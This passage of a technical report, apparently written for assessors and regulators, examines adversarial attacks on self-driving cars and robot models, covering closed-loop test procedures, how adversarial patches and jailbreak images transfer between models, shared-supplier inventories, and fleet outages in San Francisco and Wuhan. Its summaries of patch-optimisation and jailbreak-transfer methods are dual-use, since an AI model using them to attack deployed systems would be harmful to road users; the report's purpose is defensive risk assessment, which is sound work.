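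This changes what we can conclude from the lack of shared failures. Cars 3 and 4 gave identical results in every test. If they use the same supplier's software, their resistance counts as closer to one observation than two. If car 2's supplier sells the same stop-sign function to other brands, the two successful patterns may also work on cars that nobody has tested. A regulator could ask the manufacturers in confidence to name their suppliers, and anyone who repeats the test should record the suppliers from the start.

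### A closed-loop test procedure

*AD²* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, which compare a system's output with recorded driving, from closed-loop tests, in which each decision changes what the system observes next. A test on a real car can be either kind. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran trajectory models live on an Audi Q8 at three intersections. The predicted end position was up to about 8 metres off under attack and less than 0.08 metres off without one.

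The models had no control over the car, so the 8 metres is an error in the planned path. Nobody knows whether the car would have corrected itself a moment later or drifted further. The researchers also altered the list of 97 numbers that describes the car and its surroundings, which a person at the roadside can't do directly. The set-up is still useful because it tests a model with real sensors and timing before anyone lets it steer.

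*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tested whether attacks changed how robot cars drove. Each attack was run ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. For comparison, there were ten runs without an attack, and sham runs that followed the steps of an attack without changing anything. False lane lines from a projector changed the steering without slowing the car's computer. An attack that ran on the car's own processor also changed the steering, but it cut the number of images processed per second by 68.5%, so the delay may account for some of the change. Most of the attacks required access to the software, and the cars moved at only 1 to 2 metres per second because they were unsteady above 3 metres per second even without an attack. These limits make the study's design more useful to an assessor than its measurements.

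The following procedure combines these methods:

1. State the failure of concern and the safe action, such as stopping before the line. Record the software version and the suppliers of the camera, chip and perception model, and prevent updates during the test.
2. Run the complete driving software in a closed-loop simulator, with detection rates measured from printed objects at each distance. Use the results to choose the speeds and distances for the track.
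3. On a closed track, begin each run with a period of normal driving. Include runs with a clean sign, a plain object of the same size and no object at all, and mix their order so that changes in light affect them equally.
4. Drive at the speeds that the vehicle would use on the road, using soft targets in place of people and cars. Repeat the test in rain, at night and with a low sun.
5. Clear the vehicle's memory between runs by driving away from the site, and check with a clean sign that it has cleared.
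6. Leave every safeguard as the customer would have it. Then switch the safeguards off one at a time in the simulator, as Wong and colleagues did, to find out which one prevented the harm.
7. Choose the number of runs from the failure rate that matters. If no failure occurs in 10 independent runs, the true rate could still be 26%. After 30 runs the limit is about 10%, and after 300 it is about 1%.
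8. Test the same physical objects on each firm's vehicle and record which objects affected which vehicles.

As with learned controllers, a single measure can miss an attack's effect. In the physical-patch tests from *Off the Rails*, the rates of leaving the road and driving the wrong way stayed at 0%, but frontal collisions increased.

Failure counts can also miss harm. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, a driving VLA that writes out its reasoning, in closed-loop simulation. Attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of cases on the first version and 48% on the second. In scenes the model handled unsafely even without an attack, the attacks tended to make it enter the wrong lane or leave the road sooner.

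| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance | Distance left to the line or target when the vehicle stops, compared with clean runs |
| Unnecessary braking | Peak deceleration, speed lost and time stationary |
| Lane departure | Greatest sideways movement and time spent outside the lane |
| Collision | Whether contact occurs, and the speed at impact |
| Time to first failure | Seconds from the first possible detection, including failures in clean runs |
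| Safeguards | Which rule, brake or driver intervened, and at what distance |
| Computing delay | Pictures processed per second, and the time from camera to brakes |

The tester should record each firm's result for each object, because an average hides whether the same objects stop different firms' vehicles. Suppose that two firms' vehicles each stop unnecessarily for 8 of the same 40 objects. If their weaknesses were independent, the tester would expect one or two objects to stop both. If six do, the tester should look for a common cause before treating the two firms as separate risks.

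## Estimating whether an input made for one model works on another

If two firms' vehicles run the same model with identical weights, an adversarial input does not have to transfer between models, and the white-box success rate applies to both vehicles. The vehicles can still differ in their cameras, image cropping, confidence thresholds and safeguards. An assessor who learns that two firms license identical weights can therefore skip transfer tests and spend the money on closed-loop tests of each vehicle.

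For every other pair of models, the chance that an input transfers must be estimated. A sensible starting point is what the two models share, which may be an ancestor model, a visual encoder, training data or nothing known. Transfer tends to weaken in roughly that order, but the attacker's aim and method can matter as much as how the models are related.

### Why an input can fool a model it was not made for

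A model's gradient is the direction, in the space of all possible pixel changes, that raises the model's error fastest. An attacker who has only the surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient. For small changes, the effect on the target equals the effect of the best possible attack on it, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

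Suppose the best attack on the target would move its score by 5, and the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.2. An attack made for the other model would then move the target's score by 1, which is enough to change the label of a picture that scored 0.6. Two models can therefore share many adversarial inputs even if their gradients are only loosely aligned.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed in 2017 that each model is vulnerable along many directions, and that inputs transfer where the vulnerable directions of two models overlap. Demontis and colleagues explained transfer through aligned gradients in 2019. Neither account explains why models trained by different people should be vulnerable in the same directions. Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the reason lies in the training data, which contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can destroy, such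 as a faint texture found in most photographs of stop signs. Two models trained on similar photographs may both learn to rely on that texture. If so, using suppliers with different network designs gives little protection when those suppliers trained on similar data.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture on the same photographs, varying only the random seed. When they designed a pattern using some of the classifiers and added it to an image's pixels, it fooled the other classifiers about as often, or slightly less often. But when they added the change to a classifier's internal features instead, it rarely worked on classifiers other than those it was designed to attack.

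A simple model offers an explanation of why changes to pixels transfer between networks better than changes to internal features. In this model, two networks give the same answer to every picture but store their features in different coordinates. A change to the pixels therefore harms both equally. If the coordinates differ by a random rotation, a change to the internal features keeps on average only about √(2/(πH)) of its strength in the second network, where H is the number of features, and is as likely to help that network as to harm it. With 4,096 features, the change keeps about 1.2% of its strength. Adversarial signs and patches change pixels, so the result suggests that they can transfer between ordinary image classifiers.

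### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new data. Two firms that fine-tune the same open model end up with different weights, even though both started from the same ones.

The internal attacks that failed between independently developed models often worked between fine-tuned copies of the same model. Gupta and colleagues made 13 versions of one Llama 3 language model using three datasets, and many of the attacks worked as well on other versions as on the version they were designed for. The versions' internal features were still nearly aligned, with cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

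Further training can change a model enough that an input made for an earlier version mostly stops working. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for images that make a model give useful answers to harmful requests. They made an image to attack a model that had completed one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of the same model. Another AI model rated how harmful and useful the answers were. The version the image was made for scored about 87.5%. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the score of about 30% without an attack.

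Researchers built four models from identical starting parts and gave three of them extra training data. An image made for the fourth raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. When the models started from identical parts but one had an extra training stage for the connection between vision and language, nothing transferred. An assessor should therefore ask how long each firm trained its copy and which parts it changed, because transfer between systems "based on the same model" can range from nearly full to none.

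An attacker can partly make up for these differences by optimising an input on several similar models together. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image on eight models that were very similar to the target, it worked on the target almost as well as a direct attack in most cases. The exception was again the model with the extra training stage.

### A patch tested on OpenVLA's relatives and on π0

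*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest drop in robot performance. The researchers designed patches using full access to the gradients of OpenVLA-7B, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that anyone can download. They then tested the patches on models fine-tuned from OpenVLA with other researchers' newer recipe, and on π0, a VLA with a different design and different training data.

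Lu and colleagues optimised the patch mainly to move the surrogate's visual features as far as possible from those of the clean picture. The method alternates between adding faint changes to the picture that weaken the patch's effect and improving the patch until it works despite them. This is meant to make the patch exploit weaknesses that other models share rather than quirks of the surrogate. Two other objectives draw the model's attention to the patch and make the patch's features resemble words such as "put" and "left", while moving them away from the robot's actual instruction.

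The patch covered 5% of the picture and did not hide the objects the robot had to handle. Each figure in the table is the average task success over 400 attempts in LIBERO, a robot simulator with four suites of ten tasks. "Older patch" means the patch made with whichever of six earlier attack objectives did the most harm.

| Target | No patch | Simulator-trained surrogate: older patch | Simulator-trained surrogate: new patch | Real-data surrogate: older patch | Real-data surrogate: new patch |
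|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One OpenVLA relative, trained on all four suites | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
| Four OpenVLA relatives, trained on one suite each | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% | 84.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% | 89.00% | 83.50% |

The paper's label "physical" on the last two columns means that the surrogate had learned from recordings of real robots. The targets still ran in the simulator. Lu and colleagues suggest that a real robot's smoothed movements partly explain why the "physical" attacks did less harm, but this can't explain the results in the table, because those attacks weren't tested on a real robot. Their other explanation, that real recordings are more cluttered and varied than simulated ones, is more plausible.

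In a small test, a real robot failed at all three tasks in each of three trials with the patch. If that means nine independent attempts, the result is compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 72%. The paper doesn't name the model that controlled the robot or report any trials with a plain patch.

The transfer tables also lack a plain or random patch as a control. The only such control is a patch of random noise on OpenVLA itself, which lowered average success from 76.5% to 71.7%. Covering part of the picture therefore can't plausibly explain a fall from 98.25% to 5.75%, but it might explain much of π0's fall of 6 to 8.5 points. Older patches lowered π0's success by at most 3.5 points, so the new pattern probably has some effect of its own. Testing random noise on π0 would give better evidence.

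Patch size also matters. With the real-data surrogate, average success for the four single-suite relatives fell from 79.75% when the patch covered 3% of the picture to 20.75% when it covered 10%. Without a plain patch of each size for comparison, it is unclear how much of that drop comes from the pattern.

### What the mathematical bound guarantees

Lu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why a patch that strongly shifts the surrogate's features should also shift the target's. They assume that a matrix A converts the surrogate's features into the target's, apart from a residual error. The argument then has three steps:

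1. When the patch enters the picture, the target's features shift by the surrogate's shift multiplied by A, plus any change in the residual.
2. The matrix shrinks some directions more than others. Its smallest singular value, s, is the factor for the direction it shrinks most. The converted shift is therefore at least s times as long as the surrogate's.
3. In the worst case, the change in the residual points the opposite way and cancels up to r of this length.

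Together these give

target shift ≥ s × surrogate shift − r

If s and r are both 0.5 and the surrogate's features shift by 4, the target's features must shift by at least 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5. If r is 2 instead, the lower bound is zero, so the target's features might not shift at all.

As evidence for the assumption, Lu and colleagues report that a linear fit explains about 65% of the variance in the target's features. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the unexplained 35% corresponds to a typical error of √0.35, or about 59% of the features' normal spread. The fit is also an average, while r must hold for every pair of clean and patched pictures, including those with a patch designed to distort the features.

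The smallest singular value, s, is an even bigger problem. A fit can explain most of the variance while ignoring some directions completely, which makes s zero. Lu and colleagues report neither s nor r, but they describe the shared features as occupying a low-dimensional space, so s is quite likely to be near zero. Even a guaranteed shift in features might not change the robot's movement, because the rest of the target may not react to it.

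The fit is a reasonable motive for attacking features, but the simulated tests are much better evidence of transfer. Measured similarity cannot yet reliably replace such tests. In Gupta and colleagues' study, some pairs of independently developed language models scored as high as 0.99 out of 1 on one common similarity measure, yet internal attacks mostly failed to transfer between independent models.

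### A shared visual encoder

When two suppliers attach the same published visual encoder to different language models, an adversarial image that works on one product may still fail on the other. Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 vision-language models and optimised images on single models and on three groups of eight. The images always worked on the models they were optimised on but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same encoder or the same language model.

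Gupta and colleagues attribute the failed transfer to the projector, the component that converts visual features into a form the language model can use. The features after the projector differed between the models they compared. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised changes directly to the language model's visual input, the attack transferred. They therefore liken an image to a change in the model's internal features. The comparison is loose, because an image is still an input to the whole model, and their simple model predicts perfect transfer between networks that respond identically to every input. The measured difference in features after the projector is more useful evidence than this comparison.

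The negative result is weaker evidence about vehicles and robots than about jailbreaks, because a jailbreak image must make the model produce a detailed answer of a particular kind, whereas almost any wrong movement can spoil a robot's task. Schaeffer and colleagues also state that they do not claim transfer is impossible, and that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title includes a claimed success rate above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. An assessor should check what that paper counted as success before using the figure, but the claim is reason enough not to treat the 2024 failures as a general rule.

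### Patches tried across three driving models

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They tested three research models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. One patch, on a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing, was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. Another, on a motorway billboard, was meant to make it recommend turning right into a barrier. They designed each patch using one model's answers to about 6,000 queries.

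The table shows how often each model gave the unsafe advice at the crossing. The motorway rates were slightly higher in every cell.

| Patch made on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the surrogate, and report transfer rates of 73% to 91% at the crossing. By that formula, the transfer rate from LeapVAD to OmniDrive should be 72.1 / 71.7, or 101%, but they report 85%. They apparently divided by OmniDrive's own success rate of 84.4% instead. The motorway table has the same error.

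With the corrected figure, OmniDrive is the most exposed of the three models to patches made on the others, with an average transfer rate of 89%, compared with 82% for Dolphins and 81% for LeapVAD. The study instead presents OmniDrive as partly protected by its different encoder. The study's claim that shared encoders drive transfer is also hard to reconcile with its list of components, which gives each model a different encoder.

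A more serious problem is that Fernandez and colleagues ran trials without a patch but don't report how often the models gave unsafe advice in them. They also report no trials with a random patch. In the earlier tests of written commands, InternVL gave the unsafe driving answer in a third of cases with no sign present. If OmniDrive also gave unsafe advice a third of the time without a patch, a patch with no effect on it would still have a "transfer rate" of 33 / 76, or 43%. The patch made on Dolphins would then have added about 25 points to OmniDrive's rate, compared with 43 points to Dolphins' rate if Dolphins had the same baseline.

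Each cell also rests on five simulated approaches, with 8 to 12 answers from each. Even if the answers were independent, the sampling error would be about 12 to 15 percentage points either way, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance. The scores count the models' advice, so they are model-level. The study is a good reason to test for transfer between driving models, but its figures of 73% to 91% should not be used to calculate joint loss.

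### Shared training data

The ten classifiers in Gupta and colleagues' experiment shared both their data and their design, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of data. Lu and colleagues did not set out to test this effect, but their results include a more informative comparison. Their simulator-trained surrogate and one of the four single-suite targets had both learned from LIBERO-Long, the suite with the longest tasks.

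One older patch, designed on that surrogate, cut the LIBERO-Long target's success rate from 94% to 3%. The other three targets, which were trained on different suites, still succeeded in 69% to 95% of attempts. When the patch was designed on the real-data surrogate with the same attack objective, the LIBERO-Long target still succeeded in 83% of attempts. Three other older objectives produced similar results.

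Long tasks give a robot more chances to fail, which may explain some of the difference between targets. But task length can't explain why the same target did so much better when the patch came from the real-data surrogate. The most likely explanation is that the simulator-trained surrogate and the target had learned from the same scenes and tasks. Because all these models descend from OpenVLA, the comparison doesn't show whether shared data would be enough for a patch to transfer between unrelated models. It does suggest that an assessor who knows two firms fine-tuned the same open model should also ask whether they used the same data.

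### Nothing known in common

If an assessor knows of nothing that two models share, published transfer rates vary too widely to provide a default figure. The fall for π0 was small. In the tests on production cars, two of 30 combinations worked. Among ordinary image classifiers, transfer depends heavily on how the attacker builds the input. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared attack methods under the same limit on pixel changes. They made every input on ResNet-50 and tried it on other classifiers, including a vision transformer.

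| Method | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 11.9% |
| Many small steps | 99.6% | 7.5% |
| Many small steps, with momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% |
| GRA, a gradient method designed for transfer | 97.5% | 46.3% |

With momentum, each step also follows the average direction of earlier steps. Taking many small steps made the attack much stronger on the surrogate but weaker on the transformer, probably because it fitted the input to details that only the surrogate had. A tester who used only that method would report 7.5% and might conclude that the two models fail nearly independently.

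Words may transfer between unrelated models more easily than computed patterns. Gupta and colleagues optimised strings of text on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% across the targets of a single attack, and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. The models received only typed text, so this is only indirect evidence about signs. But the disguised notes in the fruit-sorting study also worked on models from three suppliers. A low transfer rate for fixed inputs doesn't rule out a shared flaw, as with KataGo's weakness.

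### Building a transfer matrix between suppliers' systems

Similarity between two systems predicts transfer only roughly, so an assessor who needs a figure has to measure it. A transfer matrix has a row for each source of adversarial inputs and a column for each supplier's system. The figures below are invented and show the share of runs in which a vehicle stopped unnecessarily, with 300 runs per cell.

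| Object designed on | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 55% | 10% |
| System B | 50% | 65% | 10% |
| System C | 12% | 11% | 60% |
| A public model | 20% | 18% | 9% |
| Nothing (plain object of the same size) | 8% | 6% | 7% |

Objects made on A stop B 49 percentage points more often than the plain object does. The assessor should treat A and B as related until someone finds the reason. The same objects stop C only 3 points more often, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 300 runs. The row for the public model matters most for attacks by outsiders.

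**Sample size.** For a rate near 50%, the sampling error is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 independent runs and 5 points with 400. A tester needs about 200 runs with each object to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% rate for the adversarial object from a 10% rate for the plain one. Runs with the same object are often not independent. In the production-car tests, every combination gave the same result three times out of three, so a hundred more runs might have added little. Thirty designs with ten runs each are therefore usually better than three designs with a hundred runs each. The matrix above would take 4,500 runs, so most of them should be done in a simulator. The tester can then repeat the cells with the highest rates on a track, along with a few of the lowest to check for failures that didn't appear in simulation.

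Every column needs the same controls as the closed-loop test, plus a random pattern of the same size. The report should give the raw rates beside any ratio, since a ratio hides the baseline. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, most methods, weak and strong alike, scored between 39% and 44% on one model that its developers had trained on adversarial images as a defence. Much of that is probably the model's ordinary error rate, but without the baseline a reader could take it for successful transfer.

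Each cell of the matrix should hold the failure rate of the whole system, with failure defined the same way for every supplier. A second matrix should hold the failure rates of the models alone, to help explain the first. If an object fools both models but stops only one vehicle, the other vehicle's safeguards probably prevented the stop, and its supplier might remove them in an update.

Pairwise rates don't determine how often all the systems fail together. Suppose 30% of the objects made using system A stop system B, and 30% stop system C. The share that stops both could be anything from 0% to 30%, and would be 9% if the failures were independent. Counting the objects that stop every fleet requires each object's result on each system.

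A low transfer rate can mean that the systems are different or that the attack was weak. High success on the surrogate doesn't rule out a weak attack, because methods that take many small steps can succeed there but transfer poorly. A better check is to test the attack on a lightly fine-tuned copy of one system. An attack that fails even on the copy is too weak to provide evidence about the other suppliers' systems. The tester should try several methods designed for transfer, choose the best on one set of objects and then measure its success rate on new ones. Reporting the highest score from the first set would overstate the true rate. If every method fails, the report should list the methods and the effort spent on them, and give the highest transfer rate consistent with the results.

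The matrix also goes out of date. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, further training reduced transfer between versions of one model, but an update that moves two suppliers to the same base model could suddenly increase transfer between their systems. The tester should keep the objects and retest them after each major release, along with newly designed ones.

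## Finding the components that firms share

A transfer matrix can show that two suppliers' systems fail on the same objects, but not why, and it takes a lot of testing, since ten suppliers make 45 pairs. An inventory of shared components helps an assessor choose which pairs to test first. It also covers failures that no test with signs or patches would reveal, such as the loss of a cloud service that several fleets need in order to move.

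### What to record at each layer

The inventory should list driving systems rather than company names. In Dubai, Uber passengers can get a driverless Apollo Go car made by the Chinese internet company Baidu, from a fleet operated by a third company, New Horizon Luxury Transport. Baidu also runs its own service in the city. A list of operators would show two fleets, although both use Baidu's driving system. Chinese robotaxi developers have largely expanded through such arrangements, supplying technology to carmakers, ride-hailing platforms and local fleet operators, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*.

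For each system, the assessor can work through these layers:

- Sensors. Record the model and firmware of each camera, lidar and radar.
- Chips. Record the chip generation and the supplier's low-level software, such as drivers.
- Driving models. Record who trained each model, which model it started from and which version is in use. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, lets two firms find out whether their model files are identical without showing them to each other. Different checksums prove little, because changing a single weight changes the code.
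- Visual encoders and robot models. Record the name and version, how much further training the firm did, and whether an attacker can download the original.
- Training data and simulators. Record purchased datasets, labelling contractors and simulators. Baidu uses its simulator, Apollo World, to train the Apollo Go fleet for operation worldwide. If the simulator draws wet roads or mirrors badly, cars in Wuhan and Dubai could inherit the same weakness.
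- Maps. Record the supplier and how often vehicles load changes.
- Update channels. Record who can send new software, to how many vehicles at once, and who can stop it.
- Cloud links and remote assistance. Record the cloud provider, mobile networks and staffing, and what a vehicle does when it can't get an answer.

Each entry also needs to state its evidence. A matching checksum is strong evidence that two models are the same, a supplier's brochure is weak evidence, and an engineer's guess should be labelled as a guess.

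### Shared chips and shared models

An adversarial input exploits what a model learned in training. If two firms run separately trained models on the same chip, an input that fools one model will not necessarily fool the other, because the chip only carries out the arithmetic. The shared chip does expose both firms to other problems, such as a hardware fault, a faulty driver or a halt in supply. If the two firms run the same trained model, they share its adversarial weaknesses even when their chips differ.

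The main suppliers of driver assistance and automated driving sell different combinations of the two:

- Mobileye has long sold its EyeQ chips together with its own trained perception software. For two carmakers with the same generation of EyeQ, a shared chip therefore often means closely related models.
- NVIDIA sells chips to firms that write their own driving software. It also offers driving software of its own and publishes Alpamayo, the driving VLA that *ReasonBreak* attacked. The words "runs on NVIDIA" don't reveal which of these a vehicle uses.
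- Qualcomm developed driver-assistance software with BMW and offers it to other carmakers along with its chips.
- Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company, sells chips both with its own driving software and for use with other firms' software.
- Momenta, also Chinese, is best known for driving software that carmakers run on other companies' chips. Two cars with different chips may therefore share a Momenta model.

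Mobileye has said that its technology is in more than 200 million vehicles. That total covers many years and several generations of chips and software, and it includes cars that have since been scrapped, so it cannot be used to work out how many cars one adversarial input could affect. For that, an assessor would need the number of vehicles running each version of each trained model, which suppliers do not routinely publish.

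Concentration can differ widely between layers. A simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen cars have the same component, which is the sum of the squared market shares. If one chip is in 60% of cars and another is in the other 40%, the chance that two cars have the same chip is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If five carmakers each have 20% of the cars and train their own models for those chips, the chance that two cars have the same model is 5 × 0.2², or 20%. But if one software supplier serves 80% of the cars across both chips and a second serves the rest, the chance is 68%. A regulator who knew only the chip shares could overestimate the risk from an adversarial sign in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

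### Encoders and robot models that anyone can download

The robot models OpenVLA, π0 and RDT all use versions of SigLIP, an image encoder that Google published, and researchers have attacked all three with patches or objects. OpenVLA combines SigLIP with a second encoder, Meta's DINOv2. But the patches made on OpenVLA had little effect on π0, so a shared encoder is a reason to test whether an attack transfers, though it doesn't predict the result.

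For robots in use, the inventory has to come from the firms that sell them, because a model's download count doesn't show how many robots use it. The count includes downloads by students, repeated automatic downloads and downloads by companies that tried the model once, while a single download could end up in ten thousand robots. An assessor should ask each robot maker which public model it started from and whether it retrained the encoder, the language model or only the part that generates movements.

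Three large failures since 2024 show why the inventory must also include updates, cloud links and staff. None is known to have involved an adversarial input.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stalled during the blackout while they waited for remote workers to confirm that they could cross junctions where the traffic signals were out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

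Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. It has more than 2,500 vehicles across all its cities, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. If all 70 assistants had been working at once, each would have looked after about 36 cars.

Accounts of how many robotaxis stalled confuse cars with stops. SFCTA (2026), the county transport authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops in the affected area during the peak of the outage. In each, the car was stopped for at least two minutes and couldn't proceed without outside help. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., which works out to about two stops per car. At two minutes or more each, the stops lasted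 at least 53 hours in total.

In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the remaining 4%, which is consistent with SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

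Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Bryant Walker Smith considered other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written soon after the blackout. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, or poor handling of the queue could have made delays longer than a lack of staff alone would have. Waymo's account best fits the queue explanation, though it doesn't show how much of the delay came from too few staff. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helping the cars in the order their requests arrived may not have been the quickest way to clear the streets.

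The shared component was Waymo's confirmation procedure, including the staff who answered the requests. A rival with its own staff would have had a separate queue, but if it had used the same outside contractor as Waymo for remote assistance, both fleets could have waited in one queue.

A Waymo manager told city supervisors that the company can now message its whole fleet during a regional outage, so cars no longer need to ask for help at traffic lights that are out (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should reduce the load on staff. But the channel that carries the message also belongs in the inventory, because one message now affects how every car behaves at those junctions.

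### Wuhan, March 2026

*Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars stopped on the road at about 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. A traffic officer said in a video that Reuters cited in The Standard that at least 100 cars had stopped. Baidu had more than 500 driverless cars in the city, according to *Táxis-robôs param na China por aparente 'falha técnica', diz polícia* (GZH, 2026), so the failure affected roughly a fifth of the fleet.

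Some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. They could open the doors, but some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes online videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

The cause is still not public. The police's preliminary finding was "system failure". *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, stated on 23 July that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details. Messages in the cars don't establish the cause. One passenger saw a notice of a "driving system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, while another told Wang that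 a recorded voice had blamed a "network issue".

The most common explanation is a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a broken link was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, states the lost link as fact and says it triggered the cars' programmed safety stop, but gives no source.

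The size of the outage leaves some doubt about whether the cloud link was the cause. If every car depended on one server and that server failed completely, all the cars on the road should have stopped. Perhaps only part of the service failed, most of the other 400 cars were parked, or the officer's figure was too low. An assessor should therefore enter "cloud link, unconfirmed" as the shared component.

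Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. The national authorities then stopped issuing new licences for cars that drive without human supervision and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The freeze on licences also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. Some cities began issuing licences again after an industry-wide review ended in late June. By 3 August, people in three Wuhan districts could book Baidu's cars again, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

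The technical failure affected one company's fleet, but the licence freeze also held back its rivals. An insurer that covers lost business should therefore record which firms depend on the same licensing authority, even if they share no technology.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon program. The update made the program try to read a 21st input when it had received only 20, so it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already installed it often kept crashing when they restarted, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

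Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. It hit airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, among others. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, which models cloud risks for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

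This failure affected many companies at once because thousands of organisations had installed the same program, and CrowdStrike could update all of them through one channel. An airline and a hospital might have had nothing else in common. Mac and Linux computers running CrowdStrike's software did not crash, which confirms that the fault lay in a specific combination of program and operating system. In San Francisco and Wuhan, the cars that stopped in each city all belonged to one operator, which had chosen their software and ran the services behind them. Those two events are good evidence that cars within a fleet can fail together, but they don't show how closely one operator's failures are linked to another's.

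Robotaxi operators could face a failure like the 2024 CrowdStrike outage if they let the same supplier update their driving models directly. If the supplier sent a faulty model to every customer at once, it could withdraw the model within the hour and still leave cars stranded for much longer. Staged updates would give it time to notice the fault while most cars still had the old version.

Market share can understate how much disruption a shared product could cause. A product on fewer than 1% of Windows computers caused widespread disruption because many of those computers ran important services. Similarly, fifty robotaxis stuck outside hospitals may do more harm than five hundred stuck in a depot. An inventory should therefore record what each system does as well as how many there are.

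### Different systems that stop in the same way

A minimal-risk manoeuvre is what an automated vehicle does when it can't continue. Koopman told Fortune that autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. Robotaxi operators worldwide commonly use remote human support, though to varying degrees, according to the Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Two firms' vehicles can therefore react in the same way even if the firms share no components.

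An attacker who wants two cars to misread a stop sign as the same speed limit has to produce the same error in both models, but stopping both cars only requires making each driving system uncertain. One might report an unknown object and the other a conflict between its camera and lidar, and both cars could end up stationary. A transfer test that counts only matching wrong labels would miss these failures, so it should also count stops and requests for help.

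Where the car stops affects how much harm follows. In an article for the Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, Smith writes that the standard example of a safe end state has always been a stop on the hard shoulder or elsewhere outside the travel lane, but that the concept has become "rather hopelessly confused". He argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve a level 4 classification, which requires the system to reach a safe state without human help. A level 3 system can rely on a person to take over.

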